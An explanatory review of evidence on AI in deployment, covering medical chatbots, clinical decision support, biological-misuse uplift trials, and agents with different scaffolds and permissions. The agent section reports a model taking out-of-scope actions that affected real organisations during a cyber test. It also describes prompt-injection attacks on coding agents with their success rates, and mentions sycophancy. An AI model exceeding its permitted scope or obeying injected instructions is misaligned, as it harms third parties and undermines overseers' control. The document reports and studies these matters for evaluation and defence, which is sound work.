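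Comments closed on 19 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading tools by how independently they act and the consequences of their errors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. If these groups are right, the existing exemption may require too much of individual clinicians.

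### General-purpose chatbots

Doctors and patients also put clinical questions to chatbots not sold as medical products. FDA regulates devices, not generative AI as such, so the maker's intended use matters here too. Software intended to give patients medical recommendations cannot use the exemption for decision support, although FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk tools. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside device regulation altogether if its maker does not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, general-purpose software is likewise not a medical device, even when people use it in healthcare.

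Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA acknowledges the spread of generative AI in healthcare but does not say which functions count as devices. Few generative AI products have gone through FDA's regulatory process. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, whereas Innolitics describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may differ over what counts as regulated use of generative AI, because UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions.

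As a result, two chatbots could give a patient the same wrong advice about insulin, and only the one its maker sells for managing diabetes would clearly be a device. Regulating every general-purpose program that can answer a medical question would be impractical, since that would include search engines. But the case for exempting chatbots is weaker when a company can see that many people use its product for medical advice and the product gives specific, personal instructions. FDA's proposed way of judging directiveness would identify such answers, but it would apply only after FDA had decided the function is a device.

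## Chatbots giving medical advice: the model alone and with its users

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on where to seek care, cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside medical device regulation, so its developer may never have to test it with patients. Developers do test models on medical questions, and the models score very well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that people using such models did far worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who didn't use them.

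### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they agreed which of five levels of care was right, from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

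The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each up to two scenarios. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models date from that year.

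| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual resources | Significantly more often than model users | About as often as model users |

The last row matters most for deciding whether a chatbot helps. The difference in performance between people with a model and people with their usual resources is called uplift, which is also measured in tests of biological misuse. Here it was roughly zero for choosing care and negative for naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the comparison group, which had no model. If a third of the model users named one, about 47 percent of the comparison group would have done so.

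The gap between 95 and 35 percent concerns the diagnosis, but what happens to a patient depends more directly on the level of care they choose. The models alone were wrong about that in 44 percent of cases, so many users would have chosen the wrong level of care even if they had all passed on the facts perfectly and followed the advice. The scoring also favored anyone who named several conditions, since one match was enough and wrong guesses weren't penalized. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so part of the diagnostic gap may reflect their shorter answers.

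The participants were not ill, either. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than a paid participant who had only read about it, or might be too frightened to describe it well, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result.

### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for conditions the models had mentioned and found a relevant one in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model. In every 100 cases, a relevant condition would appear in about 95 of the models' answers when they worked alone, in about 69 of their conversations with users, and in fewer than 35 of the users' final answers. More than half of the drop from 95 to under 35 occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

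The users don't deserve all the blame for that. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7 percent were correct, little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. A layperson told about both a migraine and a brain haemorrhage has little basis for choosing between them unless the model makes clear which one should worry them.

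The earlier loss came partly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out facts the model needed. Seven of those 16 users supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors address this problem by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history alone led to the finally accepted diagnosis in 66. A model tested on a complete written case does not have to take a history.

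The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. When a model is tested alone, it gets one fixed wording of each scenario, so its score is weak evidence of how well it handles the many wordings that people use.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

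Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the result. Bean and colleagues tried two candidates on their own data. They had preregistered the experiment with people but added these comparisons afterwards.

They first tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model answered more than 80 percent of the questions about a condition correctly, while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

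The researchers then replaced each participant with a copy of GPT-4o told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right care in 57.3 percent. The simulation reproduced some of the loss in performance seen with real participants for diagnosis, but none of it for the choice of care, where the simulated patients did as well as the models alone.

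The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. When a scenario's score with simulated patients was 10 points higher, real people's score for choosing care was only 2 to 3 points higher, and they were no better at naming conditions. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and could miss a modest relationship. But the simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did.

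Developers have since built more difficult simulated patients. *VeriSim* (2026) makes its patients communicate poorly, which lowered the scores of three medical models by about 16 to 22 points. Expert evaluators rated the patients' realism at 4.05 out of 5. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians checked 32 simulated consultations and found the patients' statements plausible and consistent with the original records. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) used a language model to check the medical facts its simulated patients expressed, and reports that 96.6 percent matched the patients' written profiles.

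These checks show that a simulated patient is believable, but not that a chatbot succeeds as often with simulated patients as with real ones. Every sentence a simulated patient writes could be plausible even if the group as a whole forgets too little or forgets the wrong things. Testing for that requires giving real and simulated people the same tasks.

Researchers have compared simulated users with real ones outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested retail tasks with users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agents' performance on moderately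 difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a developer cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

Simulated patients are still an inexpensive way to find faults. If a chatbot misses an emergency when a simulated patient describes it vaguely, the developer has found a fault to fix. But a high success rate with simulated patients is poor evidence that the public will succeed with the chatbot.

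### Have newer chatbots closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Two years later, it is still hard to tell whether they do, because the trials since then measure different things.

Some of the evidence on newer products also comes from testing the model alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how urgently it told people to seek care. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. Ordinary conversations might go better, because the test had fixed answer options and allowed no clarifying questions, or worse, because the test supplied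 facts that users would otherwise have to provide themselves.

*CARE-Bench* also gives an example from May 2026, in which a dizzy user consulted ChatGPT-5.5. The right next step was to ask the user for specific information, but the model asked only at the end of its answer, where a dizzy person could easily miss the question. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that a much stronger model can still communicate badly in the way Bean and colleagues described.

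*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Google ran with people who were about to see a doctor. The trial gave every participant the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied only its hidden instructions. Some people got a chatbot with minimal instructions. The others got one that followed set steps: it asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect at the visit, and suggested questions for the doctor. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 people.

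| | Minimal prompt | Structured steps |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors rated every step of the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

A few paragraphs of instructions therefore changed the results considerably, and scoring the model alone would not have shown this. The instructions address missing information, because the chatbot no longer relies on the patient to know what is important.

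But the trial can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because it measured preparation, not whether patients reached the right conclusion, and everyone in it had a chatbot. Doctors' ratings of a conversation also didn't correlate significantly with the patient's. At most 272 conversations were rated by both, so the trial may have missed a weak relationship, but expert approval of a chatbot's answers isn't a substitute for finding out what patients got from them.

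In another Google study, 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis doctors later confirmed in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group. Its results are encouraging for chatbots that take a history and pass it to a doctor, but they are much weaker evidence about chatbots that people consult on their own.

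### A model that checks clinicians' work

A clinician can judge a model's suggestions better than a layperson can, and already has the patient's history. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied clinicians using a model at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

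Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, treat most of Penda's patients. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read their notes as they typed. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025.

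Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

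Penda got these results only after changing how its staff used the tool. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and thought most were good, so they watched clinicians at work and found that the tool's responses were arriving too late. They made the software faster, adjusted the instructions that determined when it raised an alert, and had colleagues coach anyone who often left red alerts unresolved. GPT-4o remained the default model throughout.

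| Reduction in errors with the tool (95% confidence interval) | First month | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests ordered | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool. It stayed at about 40 percent in the other group, for whom the software calculated alerts without showing them. This difference is the clearest sign that the changes affected behaviour. The figures for errors are weaker evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap and clinicians would have become more used to the tool even without the changes. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software.

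A more basic doubt is that the doctors rated written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so the drop in errors may partly reflect better records rather than better care. Errors in history-taking, which include omissions from the record, fell the most. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference was not significant, and about 60 percent of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

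### Did patients recover better?

A second trial of an almost identical tool in Penda's clinics made patients' recovery its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed urgent care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

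Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Experts again judged the notes to be better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, leads with this finding. But the trial found no improvement in the particular decisions it checked, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics and whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment. Some of those groups were small, but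 the contrast adds to the suspicion that the tool improved the records more than the care.

The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, so bad advice does not explain the result. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases and partly in 57.3 percent, and the experts thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody added incentives to promote the tool's use.

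Suppose 20 in 1,000 treatments fail, and fully following every alert would prevent 10 of these failures. If clinicians fully follow only a fifth of the alerts, and partly following an alert has no effect, the tool prevents 2 failures. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10, so it would probably have missed a fall from 20 to 18. The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in nearly the same clinics, and some of its clinicians had probably used AI Consult and kept habits they learned from it.

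The tool can matter in individual cases. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases are too rare to show up among 9,691 patients. The researchers report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions or deaths.

No clinic could repeat a trial of that size for every new model. GPT-4o was two years old when the Kenyan results appeared in June 2026, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now far behind the best models. A clinic that changes models could instead check within weeks how many of the new model's alerts are correct and how often staff act on them. These checks would show whether staff are still not acting on good advice, but not how many patients recover.

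## Biological misuse: test answers and laboratory performance

A chatbot that helps a student understand viruses could also help somebody who wants to spread one. Developers therefore test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for this danger before releasing them. They can't wait for outcome data, as a hospital can when it introduces a sepsis alert and then counts deaths, because a single biological attack could kill a very large number of people.

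A correct answer leads to harm only if someone wants to cause harm, obtains materials and equipment, has the skill to use them, carries out many steps without a serious mistake, and escapes detection long enough to finish. Failure at any of these points can stop an attack, so the chance of harm may be small even if a model's answers are excellent. Better answers matter most when the person would otherwise have failed for lack of knowledge.

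Developers mainly use two kinds of evidence. Question tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The two gave very different impressions of models from mid-2025.

### Scores on question tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Each question requires selecting every correct statement from a list. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not consult colleagues or AI. They averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, scored higher than 94 percent of them, even on questions in their own specialities.

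Later models score far higher than the experts. *Section 2*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4 percent in April 2026, up from 48.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 on a slightly updated version of the test, and 59 percent for Claude Mythos 5, from June. The scores have levelled off, so the test now does little to distinguish the newest models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. A flat average could therefore hide progress on those tasks.

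A low score is fairly reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions correctly cannot give a novice the right answers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, points out that companies lost this reassurance once models outscored experts. A high score is harder to interpret, because experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Patients using medical chatbots had much the same difficulty.

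### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether good answers lead to successful laboratory work. Most of the 153 participants, in Massachusetts, were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. They worked alone and received safety training but no technical instruction.

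Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. All participants received four hours of training in using AI models before they were randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used a model.

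The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected models to make a large difference, and so did the subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who predicted the results.

| Completed all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
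| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The result clearly contradicts the forecast that about a quarter of novices with a model would succeed, but it does not show that models are useless to novices. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without a model, the share who succeed with one could plausibly be from about 2 to 17 percent. Both predictions in the table implied a ratio slightly above 2, within that interval. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

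Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and reached 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps more often. On one basic task, 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059 in a test for improvement only). A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

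Participants with models thought them less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without models became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a physical technique that is hard to describe in writing.

### Novices at a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices much more when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results.

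The multiple sounds more alarming than the success rates behind it, which *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, gives as about 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them. Most answers were wrong in both groups. The ratio of the two rates is 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes some statistical adjustment. The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's, because ten of the participants alternated between working with and without models instead of being randomly assigned to one condition.

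Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so some participants were not using the models as well as they could have. Even so, a novice can submit a model's answer directly in a computer-based test but has to turn it into physical work in a laboratory. This probably explains much of the difference between the trials, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

Laboratory robots could narrow that difference. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three tasks that combined biology and programming. OpenAI's o4-mini-high also wrote instructions for a robot that worked as intended in three laboratory experiments. Someone using such a robot would need less manual skill than the novices in the Massachusetts trial did, but would still have to obtain the robot and supply it with the right materials.

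### The developers' own studies

In most developers' uplift studies, people write a plan and experts grade it. These trials were once rare and small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists none by six developers and one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days.

Amazon has since run a much larger study, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 people with little relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unnamed pre-release model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones involved the model.

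Gupta and colleagues called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised with it. The 139 participants in the biological part showed no material improvement. The standard is demanding, so the model could still have helped a little.

The results for the other fields show that the quality of a model's instructions predicts uplift poorly. Experts rated the instructions expert-level or better in 69 percent of chemical cases and 68 percent of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon added safeguards and reports that the model no longer exceeded its limits when retested.

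Anthropic's trials also found that models improved written plans. According to *Section 2*, participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete plan. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from a version without safeguards. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The model tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged, so people who knew what to challenge caught more of its errors. These findings are expert opinions with no comparison group, but they suggest a model may help a trained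 biologist more than a novice.

### Is practical skill the bottleneck?

One interpretation of the laboratory trial is that question tests overstate the risk because they don't measure tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain mainly through experience. Someone with correct instructions can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. The low completion rates in both groups fit this interpretation.

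Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers very different skills. They say people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They estimated these times from their own laboratory experience. In the trial, only 9 of 153 people completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so learning individual techniques is evidently much easier than completing a series of tasks alone.

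The trial's records also show that bad advice caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a core task that began with choosing materials from a list. Participants could do this step at a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so poor practical skill seemed to explain most of the failures.

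But the participants' notebooks show that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 participants made choices that could have worked, and the models had often given incorrect advice. If the other 31 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those 29, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Seventeen of the 29 still failed, so practical skill was also a barrier.

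The trial may instead understate the risk from current models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. METR adds that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But using models more did not predict success on the one task where the researchers could check this.

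Newer models also still have trouble with some of the work done on a computer. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found stronger performance on biology questions, but that the models it tested still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would probably find more uplift, because better advice would remove one known cause of failure. The size of the increase is unknown, since better advice might only bring more novices to the point where they fail for lack of practical skill.

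### Rare, skilled and persistent users

A trial of average novices can easily miss an effect that is limited to a few unusual people. Suppose a model lets one novice in 100 succeed who would otherwise fail. A group of 77 would contain no such person 46 percent of the time. If it did contain one, a single extra success would look like chance. A larger trial would help, but no realistic trial could rule out an effect on one person in 10,000.

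Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded skilled users, so the risk from those users has to be assessed separately. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing dangerous work from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and a trained scientist's from 20 to 30 percent. The novice's chance quadruples, but the scientist's rises by 10 percentage points, as much as the combined increase for about 33 novices. Novices are far more numerous, so a risk assessment needs evidence about both groups. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. These cases don't establish that the scientists intended harm.

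A persistent attacker could also keep trying for much longer than eight weeks and switch to better models as they appeared. The trial's participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions. In other ways, the participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be. They had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, worked on separate and partly simplified tasks, and did not have to hide what they were doing.

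A computer-based trial can measure whether people reach correct answers, but not whether they could put them into practice. A planning trial covers more of the steps to an attack, but experts have to guess whether the plans would work, because nobody can ethically test them. None of these studies measures how many people want to cause harm or how often the authorities would stop them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. The smaller increase is only their judgement, but it reflects how much else has to happen between laboratory success and harm.

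Companies use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs, but good trials take longer than the few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker question tests are still reasonably accurate. The laboratory trial cost 1.9 million dollars, which a large developer can afford. This plan works best when a company keeps control of its model, because it can then tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift. A company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, after publishing them.

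## AI agents: one model with different tools and permissions

An AI agent can act on its own output because developers connect the model to tools that run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. By contrast, a novice who gets good advice from a chatbot still has to do the laboratory work.

### From text to action

Even in an agent, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the model with a list of tools and instructions for calling them. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free up disk space. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies a command, such as one that deletes a folder. The scaffold detects the call, runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops the loop.

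A chatbot could write the same command, but a person would have to copy and run it. With an agent, the scaffold can require the user's approval, send the command to an automated check, or run it immediately with no check between the output and the action.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats safety as a property of a model in a particular harness and environment. A test without tools can show only whether the model's words comply with a rule. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect of tools by giving a model the same prompts and policies on transferring funds, with and without a working transfer tool.

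An agent with the wrong permissions can do real damage even during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI responded by tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests in real time and reconsidering how it designs them, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

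### Why a test of the model alone cannot settle the matter

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

*M* is the model, *S* is the scaffold, including its prompts, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight. In the paper's example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. The first clinic's system returns the model's first answer, while the second clinic's system makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test that examines only *M* must give both systems the same score, although they behave differently. Such a test therefore cannot identify *B* in the statistical sense, however many questions it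 contains.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much scaffolds and contexts change behaviour. If the effect were small, the model's own score would be a good approximation.

To see what existing benchmarks measure, Vishwarupe and colleagues first had two trained coders rate 16 of them on eight features of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). None scored whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench was rated above 0 for users' control over how the model reaches an answer, and it received a 1. Even WildBench, which draws on more than a million logs of real chatbot conversations, scores single responses.

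The coders agreed on 120 of 128 ratings, so the audit is reliable about what these benchmarks score. It is weaker evidence about AI testing in general, because the sample contains few tests of agents and the rubric comes from research on how people work with computers, some of it by Vishwarupe and colleagues. They accept that another rubric would produce a different audit.

### The same scaffold on three models

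They then varied the scaffold directly, putting 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two raters who did not know which instructions the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2. The table shows how well the models helped users verify answers to the 12 questions that left out important details.

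| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum but had no effect on GPT-4o's. Llama scored lower with these instructions than without them, though the differences among its four scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A company that tested the instructions on Claude and then switched to a cheaper model could lose the whole benefit without noticing.

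Each figure in the table is an average of only 12 transcripts, and the GPT-4o result seems inconsistent with the paper's illustration of these instructions, a GPT-4o conversation that receives full marks. The scaffolds were only prompts, so the experiment partly measures how well each model follows instructions. Software that blocked any answer without a list of assumptions would depend less on the model. The raters judged the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would have caught more errors.

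Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that evidence from the model alone gives an upper bound for claims about the deployed system. If that refers to how well the system behaves, Claude's results contradict it. A deployed system can behave better or worse than its model, and Claude scored higher with the scaffold (2.00) than without it (0.42).

A much larger experiment found that scaffolds usually make little difference on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly or through one of three scaffolds. Measured safety fell by 0.8 percentage points with a scaffold that alternates reasoning with action, and by the same amount with one that uses several agents. It fell by 7.3 points with the third, map-reduce, which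 splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers.

The map-reduce result may reflect the test more than the models. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. Gringras found that changing the format from multiple choice to open-ended can by itself change a safety score by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

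The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which averages to an increase of just 1 point. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration, and these opposite results support that better than the small average effects do. But the models answered questions without using tools that could delete a file or send money, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a scaffold gives a model more power.

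### The same model with different permissions

Permissions can matter a lot when somebody is trying to misuse an agent. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried 72 such attacks ten times each on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

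| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a check on actions | Attacks that succeeded with an automated check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |

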